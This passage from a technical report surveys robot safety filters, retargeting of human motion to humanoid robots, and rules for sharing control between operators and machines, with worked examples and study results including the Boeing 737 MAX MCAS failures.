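ḣ ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖²/ε,

where ∇h is the gradient of h, and a smaller ε gives a larger margin. They simulated TOCABI with links 20% heavier than the filter's model and sent its hands along paths that ran into its torso. With the ordinary condition, about half of the collisions remained whatever the value of α. With the extra term and ε = 10, there were none for α up to 30. At higher values, the commands began to jitter near the boundary and collisions returned.

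The margin also needed tuning on the real robot. An operator steered TOCABI's hand towards a box, and the filter's model placed a protective sphere around each. With ε = 30, the spheres stayed apart in all four approaches. With ε = 50, they overlapped in all three approaches, by up to 8 cm. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with small values and raising them until the robot performs well enough, so safety depends partly on trial and error.

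Where the filter sits also matters. Morton and colleagues had a simulated G1 make a karate chop above a table that its hand was not allowed to touch. A filter can correct the reference motion before the robot's policy tries to follow it, or correct the joint torques that come out of the policy. With one of the two policies they tested, the share of video frames in which the hand broke the limit was:

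| Filter | Frames in violation |
|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| On the reference motion | 12.6% |
| On the joint torques | 0.28% |
| On both | 0.05% |

Correcting only the reference fails because the hand overshoots it. On the real robot, the torque filter alone allowed small violations during fast movements, because the robot's friction and inertia differed from the model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the commanded position stayed at least 50.00 mm from protected objects, but the measured position came within 49.04 mm because the arm lagged behind the command. That error of about 1 mm is small compared with the 5 cm margin, but a faster or heavier arm could overshoot by more.

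Zhang and colleagues measured how much task performance a robot loses when a filter makes it more cautious. A simulated G1 had to follow velocity commands while staying out of areas that stood for people. Without a filter, it stayed out in 80% of episodes. A simple barrier filter at its most cautious setting raised this to 99.95% but kept only 86% of the unfiltered task score. At its least cautious setting, the filter kept 98% of the score, but the robot stayed out in only 94.8% of episodes. Their learned filter, paired with a policy trained to work with it, matched the 99.95% and kept 97% of the score. Some conservatism therefore comes from a crude description of the safe set, and a better description can remove it.

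### Getting stuck

A minimum-change filter picks the safe command closest to the operator's present one, without planning toward a goal. If an operator drives a robot straight at a pillar, the nearest safe command is usually to slow down and stop in front of it. Steering round the pillar would serve the operator better, but it would change the present command more.

Liu and colleagues met this problem at the 5 cm boundary, where the tool would have stayed for as long as the operator kept pushing. They added a rule for this case that returns the arm to its starting pose, where it waits until the operator recalibrates and explicitly resumes. The return worked in 11 of 12 rounds. In the other, the tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the neighbouring switch, and the filter could no longer compute its constraints. The arm froze for 61 seconds, until the operator requested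 a manual return. The freeze could not end on its own, because nothing would change while the arm was still and the software had no time limit. The headset showed the operator whether the filter was correcting the command or waiting.

A filter that checks only one step ahead can also select a command that leads to failure later. Morton and colleagues had a simulated robot walk under a bar at head height. It could avoid the bar by bending backwards or forwards, but only bending forwards kept it stable. Both movements keep the head clear of the bar at the next step, so the barrier condition does not distinguish between them. The team expects a human operator to make this choice in teleoperation, and says an autonomous robot would need another layer of planning.

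### When no allowed command exists

The cart in the report's opening example was 1 m from its line, moving at 2 m/s. With a wall at the line, h is −1 m and the barrier condition becomes u ≤ −1.5 m/s², which the brake cannot deliver. Projection is undefined because no achievable command satisfies the condition. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a filter in this situation returns no command.

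The usual remedy is a slack variable s that loosens the safety constraint, with a penalty on its size. The filter then minimises (u − u_p)² + λs² subject to u ≤ −1.5 + s, and the brake's limit stays fixed. *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (2026) explains that the slack belongs on the safety constraint because loosening the mechanism's limits could produce commands that damage the robot and would not make the safe motion possible.

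The price λ has to be high enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) gives a formula for problems with a single constraint, which for the cart amounts to

u = u_p − e/(1 + 1/λ),

where e is the amount by which the order exceeds the limit. If the supervisor orders +1, e is 2.5. With λ = 1, the result is −0.25 m/s², so the cart brakes at quarter strength just before a crash because the filter is still compromising with an order to speed up. With λ = 4 or more, it brakes fully.

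A squared penalty also weakens the filter when a safe command does exist. At 3 m from the wall, with λ = 100, the cart brakes at 0.485 m/s² instead of 0.5. Schoellig and colleagues describe a penalty proportional to s itself, which avoids this if λ is large enough. For the cart, λ = 4 gives exactly 0.5 m/s² of braking at 3 m and full braking at 1 m.

If the machine can still recover, the filter should also lead it back to safety. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the predictive filter to do this after an unexpected disturbance or an infeasible start.

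Sometimes the filter finds no allowed command only because its model is too narrow. In one test by Morton and colleagues, an obstacle moved towards a standing humanoid. The filter's model assumed that a foot on the ground could not move, so a collision looked unavoidable, although the robot could have stepped away. Morton and colleagues added a second, simpler barrier that triggers walking in such cases. It works in most of them but has no firm guarantee.

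When failure is unavoidable, Zhang and colleagues' filter picks the action with the least predicted harm. Their simulated cart braked as hard as possible, and the resulting harm matched that of the mathematically best controller. They also pushed a simulated G1 robot that was standing near a protected area. The robot stayed out of the area in 22% of episodes without a filter and in 85% with theirs, barely more than with the best simple barrier filter. In the episodes where every method failed, their filter reduced how far the robot entered the area by about 40% compared with no filter.

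A real G1 robot with this filter kept its balance after a light push. After a hard push, it fell in the direction away from the boxes that represented a person, because the filter protects the area rather than the robot's balance. There were too few demonstrations to estimate a failure rate, and the measure of harm does not include how hard the robot would hit someone.

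## Adapting human movement to a robot's body

A filter can only check commands expressed in the robot's terms, such as joint speeds. But people often correct a humanoid robot by making the movement themselves while a headset or motion-capture system records them. Someone then has to decide which robot movement counts as equivalent to the human one. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem, a term that *DIRIGENt* (2025) credits to Nehaniv and Dautenhahn.

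Suppose a person's upper arm is 30 cm long, the forearm and hand together are 40 cm, and the elbow is bent at a right angle. The hand is then 50 cm from the shoulder. If the robot's two arm segments are 25 cm each, the same bend puts its hand only about 35 cm from its shoulder. The robot can reach 50 cm only with its arm completely straight, so it can copy the bend or the reach, but not both. The reach probably matters more if the person was picking up a cup, and the bend if they were dancing.

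*Human to Robot Whole-Body Motion Transfer* (2019) defines the problem formally. From a corresponding starting posture, the robot must find actions that lead through corresponding subgoals to corresponding poses. This definition leaves open what "corresponding" means. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) notes that Nehaniv called a later paper "Nine Billion Correspondence Problems" because a learner may need to adjust so many things. One answer is to define a distance between the two bodies and minimise it. Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues did this in simulation in *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020). A designer can also match only what happens to the object, or only the task. But *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that matching only the task can leave the robot to work out how to move safely,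 keep contact and recover from failures.

### Matching poses

Converting a human motion into one for a robot with a different body is called retargeting. Geometric retargeting uses inverse kinematics, which means calculating the joint angles that put given body parts in given places. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, describe a widely used method, GMR. The user pairs human body parts with robot ones, and the software aligns the two resting poses and scales the human positions to the robot's proportions. For each frame, it then looks for the joint angles that minimise

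Σ wᵢ · (orientation error of part i)² + Σ vᵢ · (position error of part i)²,

where wᵢ and vᵢ are weights and every joint has to stay within its range.

This formula doesn't include the floor, the robot's weight or the strength of its motors, so a motion that matches well can still be impossible to perform. Suppose a person's hips move 60 cm forward over a planted foot, and the robot's legs are two thirds as long. With the same leg angles, the robot's hips move only 40 cm relative to its foot. If the retargeted motion keeps the full 60 cm, the foot has to slide the other 20 cm.

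Scaling every distance to two thirds stops the feet from sliding, but the robot still can't copy a jump exactly. A person who jumps 45 cm high is in the air for about 0.61 seconds. The scaled jump is 30 cm high and still lasts 0.61 seconds, but anything that rises 30 cm lands again after 0.49 seconds. Stronger motors can't help, because nothing the robot does in the air changes how fast its centre of mass falls, so it can match the scaled height or the original timing but not both.

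A pose that is stable for a person can also topple a robot whose weight is distributed differently, and a fast movement may need more torque than a joint can deliver. The calculation that adapts the movement can also go wrong. In *Make Tracking Easy*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) retargeted a simple arm raise with GMR. The solution got stuck near a limit of the shoulder joint for 0.4 seconds, then jumped by about 1.5 radians (86°) within 0.2 seconds.

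*Human2Humanoid* (2026) counts a foot as skating if it is low enough to be touching the ground but moves sideways faster than a set tolerance. *OmniRetarget* (2025), which introduces a geometric method with stricter constraints, reports significant skating and penetration in three popular retargeters, including GMR. *OmniTrack* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) examined two collections of human motion retargeted to the Unitree G1 and found that parts of the robot passed through the floor or each other 20.3% of the time in one and 67.7% in the other.

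A policy can often learn a motion despite these flaws. Araújo and colleagues trained policies on 21 motions, retargeted in several ways, and the policies could follow most of them. A few motions became difficult or impossible to learn because the retargeted versions had feet below the floor, intersecting body parts or sudden spikes in speed.

### The dilemma for the learner

The policies in these experiments learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Part of that reward, the tracking reward, is for staying close to a reference, the motion the policy is supposed to follow. Esteban, Siu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shooting for Contact* that when the reference is infeasible, a strong tracking reward pulls the policy towards the impossible motion, while a weak one lets it drift away from the intended motion.

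A simple model shows why tuning the reward doesn't solve this. Suppose the reference leans the robot's hips r cm forward, and the robot falls if it leans more than 20 cm. The policy chooses the lean x that minimises

w(x − r)² + x²,

where w is the strength of the tracking reward and x² stands for everything that favours staying upright. The solution is x = wr/(w + 1). With w = 4, a reference of 10 cm produces a lean of 8 cm, which is close enough, but a reference of 30 cm produces 24 cm and the robot falls. With w = 1, the robot survives the 30 cm reference by leaning 15 cm, but it leans only 5 cm when the reference is 10 cm, although it could easily have managed all 10. The largest weight that keeps it standing in both cases is 2, and this still cuts the 10 cm lean to 6.7 cm.

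A policy could treat infeasible references differently if it could identify them, but Li and colleagues argue that a real robot usually can't, because its sensors don't measure quantities such as its global position and velocity. Most remedies therefore deal with the reference before the final policy trains on it.

### Discarding bad motions

The simplest remedy is to discard motions that fail a test. After geometric retargeting, Zhao and colleagues discard a segment if any joint moves faster than the hardware allows, if the robot intersects itself in more than 5% of frames, or if its lowest foot is more than 10 cm off the ground on average. The last rule also removes motions of people sitting on chairs, because the recordings contain the person but not the chair.

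Filtering left many motions near the joints' limits. GMR's output had a joint within 0.05 radians of its limit in 43.2% of test frames. When Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to do the retargeting, using geometric data without physical repair, the figure was 38.9%. It fell to 16.8% when they added motions repaired in simulation.

Discarding infeasible motions makes sense for a library of thousands of clips, but less sense for a correction, where the discarded motion may be the only record of what the person wanted. An alternative is to keep the motion but give it less weight in training.

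### Tracking a geometric reference in simulation

Another remedy is to have a simulated robot follow the geometric reference as closely as it can, and to keep the motion it actually makes. Roux, De Matteïs and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos*, set out how this differs from the alternatives. Let x be the recorded positions of the person's joints, Q a robot motion, K(Q) the positions of the robot's matching points, and S(U) the motion that a physics simulator produces from the motor commands U. The three approaches are:

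- geometric: choose Q to minimise the distance from K(Q) to x
- indirect: choose U to minimise the distance from S(U) to the geometric solution
- direct: choose U to minimise the distance from K(S(U)) to x

The feasible set consists of every motion S(U) that the simulator can produce. Of the three approaches, only the geometric one searches outside this set.

*DynaRetarget* (Dhédin, Taouil and colleagues, 2026) uses the indirect approach for a G1 that lifts, kicks and pushes boxes. An earlier method, SPIDER, planned only 1.2 seconds ahead and could not revise commands it had already executed. If the robot dropped the box early, it rarely recovered. DynaRetarget starts with a short stretch of the motion and gradually extends it, and keeps adjusting the earlier commands as it does so. In one clip, the robot kicks a box that slides to a stop after one second. The commands for the kick kept improving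 until the plan was about 3.4 seconds long. The method succeeded in all ten runs on this clip, whereas optimising the full 4.6 seconds from scratch always failed.

Dhédin and colleagues tested their method on 285 motions, counting a result as successful if the box stayed within 10 cm and 25° of its intended path on average. The method succeeded in 75–77% of cases, compared with 38% for SPIDER. Part of the gain came from a more detailed objective, since the method's success rate was 62% with an objective similar to SPIDER's. They then trained policies on eight motions. These policies succeeded in 97% of episodes, compared with 79% for policies trained on OmniRetarget's geometric references.

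### Optimising over the robot's dynamics

The indirect approach inherits the geometric solution's errors. Roux and colleagues compared it with the direct approach on 236 motion-capture clips and three humanoids, using the same solver and computing budget. The direct approach kept the pelvis within 10 cm of its intended path in 56% of runs, compared with 31% for the indirect approach, and its average error at the hands and feet was 43% lower. In most failures the robot stayed upright, drifting off course when a clip was too fast for it.

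Most of the improvement came from matching positions instead of joint angles. With an 80 cm leg, a 2° error at the hip moves the foot by nearly 3 cm, and balance most often requires changing the human pose at the feet. When Roux and colleagues increased the weight on matching joint angles, the share of runs that drifted by more than 50 cm rose from 1.7% to 91.5%. Using the human recording itself as the target made little difference when the geometric solution was accurate. When they deliberately degraded that solution, methods that followed it reproduced more than half of the added error.

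The result is feasible only in the simulator. On a real H1-2, a human-sized robot, foot contacts during a walk differed from the person's in 9.4% of frames, compared with 3.7% in simulation.

Instead of relying on a simulator, Zhang, Haener and colleagues (2026), in *Kinodynamic Motion Retargeting for Humanoid Locomotion via Multi-Contact Whole-Body Trajectory Optimization*, write the physics as explicit constraints. Their objective keeps the robot near a geometric reference and penalises large accelerations, torques and contact forces. The constraints are:

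- the motion obeys the equations of rigid-body dynamics
- a planted heel or toe has zero velocity
- contact forces stay within the limits of friction, and the foot doesn't tip over its edge
- torques and joint angles stay within their limits

The optimiser needs the times when each heel and toe is planted, which come from the forces measured under the person's feet and the speed of each heel and toe. Policies trained on the results had an average position error of 9.1 mm when walking, compared with 14.7 mm with GMR. But each policy was scored against its own reference, so the difference may be partly because the new reference was easier to follow. The optimiser took 1.5 to 5 minutes to process 800 frames, while GMR took 7 to 10 seconds.

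Esteban and colleagues combine the two ideas. A gradient-based optimiser follows the reference, the simulator determines how each state leads to the next, and the designer can add hard constraints, such as a required walking speed. They tested the method on a backflip planned with a model that treats the robot as a single rigid block. Policies trained on the unrefined motion failed to land any of 75 attempts, and so did policies trained after a refinement based on Zhang, Haener and colleagues' approach. Policies trained on the motion optimised with the full simulator landed all 75.

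Success rates from different papers aren't comparable because each paper defines success differently. Esteban and colleagues, however, ran several methods on the same motion, a backflip that lands on the hands, knees and feet. The errors in this table cover only successful landings.

| Source of the reference | Landed, of 75 | Average joint error |
|---|---|---|
| *OmniRetarget* | 7 | 0.157 rad |
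| The motion dataset's own G1 version | 60 | 0.195 rad |
| Dhédin and colleagues | 74 | 0.237 rad |
| Esteban and colleagues | 74 | 0.159 rad |

Even the dataset's version, in which the knees clip into the ground, led to 60 landings. Both physics-based methods did better, and direct optimisation produced the smaller error. But this is only one very demanding motion, and Zhang, Haener and colleagues suggest that simpler motions may not need this treatment.

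### Generating references with a simulated policy

A policy can also repair flawed references. Li and colleagues first train a policy in simulation to follow them. It receives information that a real robot would not have, such as the robot's exact position and which parts are in contact, but the simulated motors have the real robot's torque limits. They record what the simulated robot does and use the recordings as references for a second policy, which receives only the data that the real robot's sensors provide.

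The first policy is subject to the same dilemma as any other learner, but it has better information about what is possible. The second policy doesn't have to repeat the compromise. The recordings contained no floating or penetration, and the joints were on average 16 to 21 mm from their original positions.

Li and colleagues then compared policies trained on raw and repaired references, pushing the simulated robot at random. As the training set grew from 5 clips to 40, success fell from 95.1% to 88.2% with raw references and from 98.1% to 92.6% with repaired ones. Policies trained on repaired references also stayed closer to the original motion (45 mm against 51 mm). On 24 difficult sequences, the full method succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 67% to 70% for three other ways of training on raw references. On motions that weren't in the training data, the gap almost disappeared (96.9%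 against about 96.5%).

Zhao and colleagues use simulated policies to produce training data for their retargeting network. They group similar motions, train an expert policy for each group, and record about 30,000 pairs of human and robot motions. The trained network then converts new motions without a simulator. Policies trained on its output succeeded in 82 of 92 test cases, compared with 74 for GMR. Six of the eight extra successes were on short clips.

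*ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reference motion while the policy is still learning to follow it. The user pairs a few of the human's body parts with the robot's. An inner loop trains the policy to track the reference, and an outer loop shifts the reference's positions and angles to reduce the remaining error. Limits on these shifts keep the reference close to the human motion. The method can also transfer human motion to a four-legged robot. It removes sliding feet, but it does not guarantee that the robot can perform the motion unaided, because the simulation allows an extra force on the robot's trunk that no motor provides.

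### Adjusting a live operator's commands

These methods mostly work on complete recordings, but in live operation the system has to act without knowing what the operator will do next. Some of the methods are also slow. Roux and colleagues' method, for example, needs between 45 seconds and 3 minutes of computing per second of motion.

Li and colleagues use a simulated robot that follows the operator's movements, and the real robot follows the simulated one. They report smooth and stable motion even with noisy input from a headset, but give no success rate for live operation.

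In *Stability-Aware Retargeting for Humanoid Multi-Contact Teleoperation*, McCrory, Orsolino and colleagues (2025) studied a humanoid that braces one hand against a wall to reach a canister with the other. At each moment, their system calculates the horizontal positions of the centre of mass at which the feet and the bracing hand could hold the robot still, given the friction at each contact and the joints' torque limits. These positions form the stability region, and the stability margin is the distance from the centre of mass to the region's nearest edge.

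Moving the centre of mass inwards would increase the margin, but it could also pull the other hand away from the canister. McCrory and colleagues prefer to move the edge outwards. The arm motors are weaker than the leg motors, so the arm often determines where the edge is. A different posture can let the arm carry more load.

The operator keeps full control of the grasping hand and steers the centre of mass with a joystick, but the centre of mass must stay at least 4 cm inside the region. Before the bracing hand touches the wall, the system may slide its target along the surface. After contact, it may change the hand's angle, the height of the centre of mass, and the orientation of the chest and pelvis. It makes these changes only when a small movement would noticeably increase the margin, by roughly 1 cm for every 10° of joint motion. In the hardware tests, it also made none of these changes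 when the margin was above 15 cm.

To test the system, McCrory and colleagues recorded an operator's inputs and replayed them with and without the adjustments. In three simulated scenes, adjusting only the posture increased the average margin by 20%. Moving only the hand reduced it by 3%, perhaps because the system has to choose the spot from the robot's current posture, before the operator leans on the hand. Doing both increased it by 27%, and the robot retrieved the canister every time. On the real robot, the average margin rose by only 7%.

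The simulated robot could generally withstand a harder push when the margin was larger. But the model assumes slow movement, and the replayed inputs could not show how an operator would react when the robot's chest and pelvis moved without a command.

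## Dividing control between person and machine

Control of the humanoid that braced one hand against a wall was divided fairly clearly, with the operator moving the grasping hand and the system adjusting the posture. Conflict is harder to avoid when both control the same quantity, such as the direction of a wheelchair. Shared control then needs arbitration, a rule for how much each party determines the final action.

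### Four arbitration rules

Under switching, either the person or the machine has full control at any given time. In HG-DAgger, for example, the person takes control in unsafe regions and then returns it to the machine.

Linear blending takes a weighted average of the two commands:

u = K_h·u_h + K_R·u_R, where K_h + K_R = 1.

Here u_h is the person's command and u_R is the machine's, and the weights can change from moment to moment. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, lists some quantities designers use to set the weights, such as confidence in the machine's path, the operator's reliability and the smoothness of the motion. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* that blending becomes switching if one weight is 1 and the other is 0. Commands such as "up" and "right" on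 a grid have no average, so the paper blends their probabilities instead. With equal weights, the robot would go up half the time and right half the time.

Under minimum intervention, the machine executes the person's command if it is safe, and the nearest safe command otherwise. Projection and most of the safety filters described earlier follow this rule.

Joint inference treats both the person's and the machine's plans as uncertain. The system estimates how likely the person is to want each path and how good each path is by the machine's own criteria. It then looks for a pair of paths, one for the person and one for the machine, that both score well and lie close together, and executes the machine's path.

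### How two safe commands can average into a crash

Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar, and its centre must pass at least 0.6 m to either side to clear it. The person steers to pass 1 m to the left. The planner rates the right side slightly better and steers to pass 1 m to the right. If the two commands are averaged with equal weights, the wheelchair drives straight into the pillar.

In general, the wheelchair passes 2K_R − 1 metres to the right of the pillar's centre (negative values mean left). It clears the pillar only if K_R is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Trautman uses a case like this to argue that no choice of weights is satisfactory. Similar weights cause a crash. A much larger weight for the machine overrides a person whose choice was safe, and a much larger weight for the person means the machine isn't helping.

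Joint inference avoids the crash because it also considers the planner's second choice. If the system takes the person's input at face value, it picks the path f that maximises

p(f) · exp(−(f − h)²/(2γ)),

where h is the person's path, p(f) is the planner's rating of path f, and γ sets how much disagreement the system tolerates. Suppose the planner's ratings form two narrow peaks, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the right-hand peak is 1.5 times as high as the left. With γ = 0.25 m², the left route still scores about 1,460 times as high as the right one once the formula takes the person's command into account, so the wheelchair goes left. If the person steers straight at the pillar instead, both routes are equally far from the command. The planner's preference then decides, and the wheelchair passes 0.96 m to the right.

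Trautman proves that blending is the special case of joint inference in which each party has only one plausible plan. When either party has several plausible plans, the blend is generally not the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the person, however one measures agreement. Someone still has to choose γ in joint inference, although Trautman presents the method as a way to avoid hand-tuned weights. With γ = 0.01 m², a person who steers straight at the pillar pulls the wheelchair to within 0.5 m of the pillar's centre, and the wheelchair crashes.

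### Replies to the objection

Blending is simple to build, and it lets a designer adjust the amount of help gradually. It also works well when the two paths are close together, and Trautman accepts that it gives the best answer in that case.

Many systems make such agreement more likely by first predicting the person's goal and then planning towards it. In the pillar example, the joystick points left, so the planner would choose a route on the left too. Trautman objects that this uses the same evidence twice, once to choose the machine's path and again in the average. That could give a noisy command too much influence, but in this example it would be harmless.

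Designers can also add a guard that ignores commands that appear unsafe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes cases where a guard blocks a good command. In one, a crowd waiting for a lift blocks a robot's way. The operator hears the lift coming and steers straight ahead, knowing the crowd is about to clear, but the guard rejects the command. In another, a driver makes eye contact with someone in heavy traffic and sees a chance to merge, but the guard keeps the car where it is. Without a guard, however, a startled driver who looks up and jerks the wheel could send the car into oncoming traffic.

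Trautman argues that joint inference handles all of these cases, because it keeps unlikely but safe paths under consideration and excludes paths known to be blocked. These are thought experiments, though, and the outcome depends on how the planner rates each path. If the planner assigns zero probability to the path through the crowd, joint inference ignores the operator's input, as the guard does.

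Another option is to check the blend itself. Cubuktepe and colleagues choose the machine's commands so that the blended behaviour meets a formal requirement while staying as close as possible to the person's own behaviour. The requirement might be that a wheelchair reaches an exit with at least a given probability of not hitting a robot vacuum cleaner that moves at random. The method needs a probabilistic model of the surroundings and another of how the person steers. They learn the second model by having people do the task in a simulation.

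The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues had ten able-bodied people drive a simulated wheelchair through narrow corridors and a doorway. With a switch operated by sipping and puffing, they averaged 29.0 collisions without help, 9.4 with blending and 5.4 with joint inference. With switches in a headrest, the averages were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2. Neither method helped significantly with a joystick. The analysis excludes three other participants who could not complete the course with the sip-and-puff switch, although people like them may need help the most.

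The blending rule in this test gave the planner a very high weight near obstacles. This probably explains why averaging rarely caused a crash, but it also let the planner override the person where the choice of side mattered.

Two other comparisons favour the alternatives to blending. *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) reports that joint inference was safer, particularly for novices. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found that blending produced unsafe movements near obstacles, as theory predicts. However, *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) notes that in earlier work, users felt less comfortable with an alternative to blending even though it performed better in some situations.

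### Two user studies of minimum intervention

Minimum intervention avoids the crash in the pillar example without comparing routes. The person's path to the left is safe, so the machine leaves it alone.

*Safety with Agency* tested this rule on 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. Of these, 29 drove with a minimum-intervention filter, 29 with a "last-resort" filter and 25 with no assistance. The last-resort filter is a form of switching in which the driver has full control until the car is about to leave the safe set, and then an emergency policy takes over completely. Both filters used the same learned estimate of safety, so the study compares arbitration rules rather than safety models. Each person drove for 5 minutes without assistance, 10 minutes under the assigned condition and another 5 minutes without assistance. Before the middle session, everyone was told only that they might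 receive AI assistance.

The minimum-intervention filter accepts a command u in state x if

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x),

where V is the best safety margin the car can maintain from its present state, and Q is the best it can maintain if it executes u first. The γ here is unrelated to the one in joint inference. The team set it to 0.7, so a single command could use up at most 30% of the margin. When the driver's command fails this test, the filter tries 2,000 mixtures of that command and the emergency policy's command, and executes the acceptable mixture closest to the driver's. In effect, this is linear blending with the machine's weight kept as small as safety allows. A search over all possible commands had given unsatisfactory safety, because the learned estimate of Q contained errors.

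Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, tested a similar rule on 66 people. Each participant used a joystick to guide a simulated robot through a maze to a series of goals, once with the assistive controller and once without. One group used the controller first and the other used it second, and everyone practised for two minutes each time. The joystick set the robot's acceleration, so the robot kept moving after the person let go. The controller had an exact model of the robot's dynamics. It counted a command as safe only if the robot could stay safe indefinitely afterwards.

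The robot never hit an obstacle while the controller was on, as expected with an exact model. In the racing study, the minimum-intervention filter reduced failures to nearly zero, significantly fewer than with no assistance. Most of the improvement came from keeping the car on the track, since collisions with the other car did not fall significantly. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

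Performance improved clearly only in the maze, where people finished faster with the controller than without it, even when unassisted driving was free of collisions. Lap times in the racing study did not differ significantly between groups.

The maze participants also reported a lower workload with the controller, including less mental demand, effort and frustration. The racing study did not measure workload.

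Drivers felt significantly more in control with the minimum-intervention filter than with the last-resort one, although it intervened more often (30.3% of the time, against 19.7%). Its average change to the driver's input was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305, with steering, throttle and brake each measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Frequent small changes seem to bother drivers less than larger, less frequent ones. Drivers without assistance felt the most in control, though not significantly more than the minimum-intervention group. A modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

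In the maze, people felt the robot followed their actions more accurately when the controller was on, even though the controller sometimes changed their commands. Crashing and restarting may have felt like a greater loss of control than having a command changed. Expectations may also have raised the ratings, because the questionnaire mentioned the assistive controller by name.

Chaubey and colleagues also tried the controller on a real robot arm, where an operator steered a 19 mm peg through passages 32 mm wide. The arm avoided collisions in five trials, despite measurement noise and delay.

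### How assistance changes the operator

One maze participant reported taking shorter, more aggressive routes with the controller on, and moving slowly, ready to stop, with it off. Participants who used the controller first also took longer when they later went without it. In the racing study, drivers who had used either filter got slower in the last session, when it was off, while the unassisted group kept improving. Those differences were not significant, but they are consistent with the maze results. How someone drives with assistance can therefore be a poor guide to how they would drive alone.

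This is a problem for arbitration rules that adapt to the operator. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, examine rules that keep a pilot's workload within a band, where workload is the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. If the band's limits depend on how the aircraft is actually flying, faulty assistance can shift them by pushing the aircraft off course. The pilot's workload changes and the limits move with it, so the filter keeps letting the faulty commands through.

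For example, suppose a rule allows workload to rise by up to 10% a minute from its latest value. A fault that raises workload by 10% every minute never breaks the rule, but after ten minutes the workload is 2.6 times its starting level. A rule that limited workload to 10% above its unassisted level would have stopped the fault after the first 10% rise.

Uzun and Yildiz use this second kind of comparison. While the aircraft flies, their system simulates the same aircraft and pilot without assistance and takes the workload limits from that simulation. It also limits how far the actual flight may depart from the simulated one. The filter can always satisfy these limits by switching the assistance off.

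They tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter. A mathematical model took the place of the pilot, whose task was to follow a changing pitch angle. The table shows how the tracking error changed compared with the simulated pilot alone.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
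| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter keeps every fault contained, but it also removes more than half of the benefit of working assistance. The model pilot responds the same way throughout, whereas real pilots often push harder when an aircraft responds late. A simulation of the unassisted pilot could therefore be wrong exactly when the filter depends on it.

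### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An automatic system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was meant to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high, by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which gave a false high reading on both flights, so it pushed the nose down.

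The pilots correctly used switches on the control column to move the stabiliser back. MCAS stopped while they held a switch, but it could start again a few seconds after they released it. The pilots could also raise the nose by pulling the column back, but this was no longer sufficient once MCAS had moved the stabiliser far enough.

Uzun and Yildiz attribute the failures to a fixed assignment of control authority combined with faulty sensor data. The arbitration rule was essentially switching, since the pilots controlled the stabiliser only while they held a switch. But the other rules might not have done better with the same false reading. A minimum-intervention filter could have classed the pilots' commands as unsafe, and joint inference could have assigned a nose-up path almost no probability.

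Boeing's redesign limits the damage a bad sensor reading can do. MCAS now compares two sensors, and it acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column.

### Who should have final authority

Whether the person or the machine should have control depends on what is uncertain. If it is unclear what the person wants, or if the person has information that the machine's sensors lack, like the operator who heard the lift coming, the person should choose among the safe options. If the question is whether the machine can physically carry out a command, a well-tested model should decide, because people are poor at judging braking distances and points of no return by eye. The machine should also be able to reject a startled driver's jerk of the wheel if its information about the road is reliable.

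If the machine's sensors may be faulty, the person should be able to switch the automation off and keep it off. This works only if the person has time to recognise the fault and can control the machine manually. A Gripen pilot could not fly the aircraft without its stabilising computer, so a machine like that needs independent sensors that can outvote a faulty one.

These recommendations come from individual cases, and neither user study tested them by giving people faulty assistance. They are also hard to apply, because a machine often cannot determine which kind of uncertainty is present. MCAS, for example, relied on one sensor, so it could not distinguish a pilot correcting a false alarm from one raising the nose dangerously.

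Designers disagree about whether the driver or the machine should have the final say, partly because they expect different errors. Suppose drivers give a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and a sensor fault makes a safe command appear dangerous equally often. Half of the machine's overrides will then be wrong, even though its sensors work almost all the time. A designer who expects careless drivers and good sensors will give the machine the final say.

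Cubuktepe and colleagues note that giving the machine more weight when control is shared can improve accuracy on the task, but that people usually prefer to keep as much control as possible.

The aircraft and racing filters rest on opposite assumptions about whether the person or the machine is the safer fallback. Uzun and Yildiz's aircraft filter ultimately switches the assistance off, which is safe only if the pilot can fly unaided. The racing filter in *Safety with Agency* ultimately executes the emergency policy's command, so that policy must have learned to handle the situation for the fallback to be safe.

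## Stop commands for robots that must keep their balance

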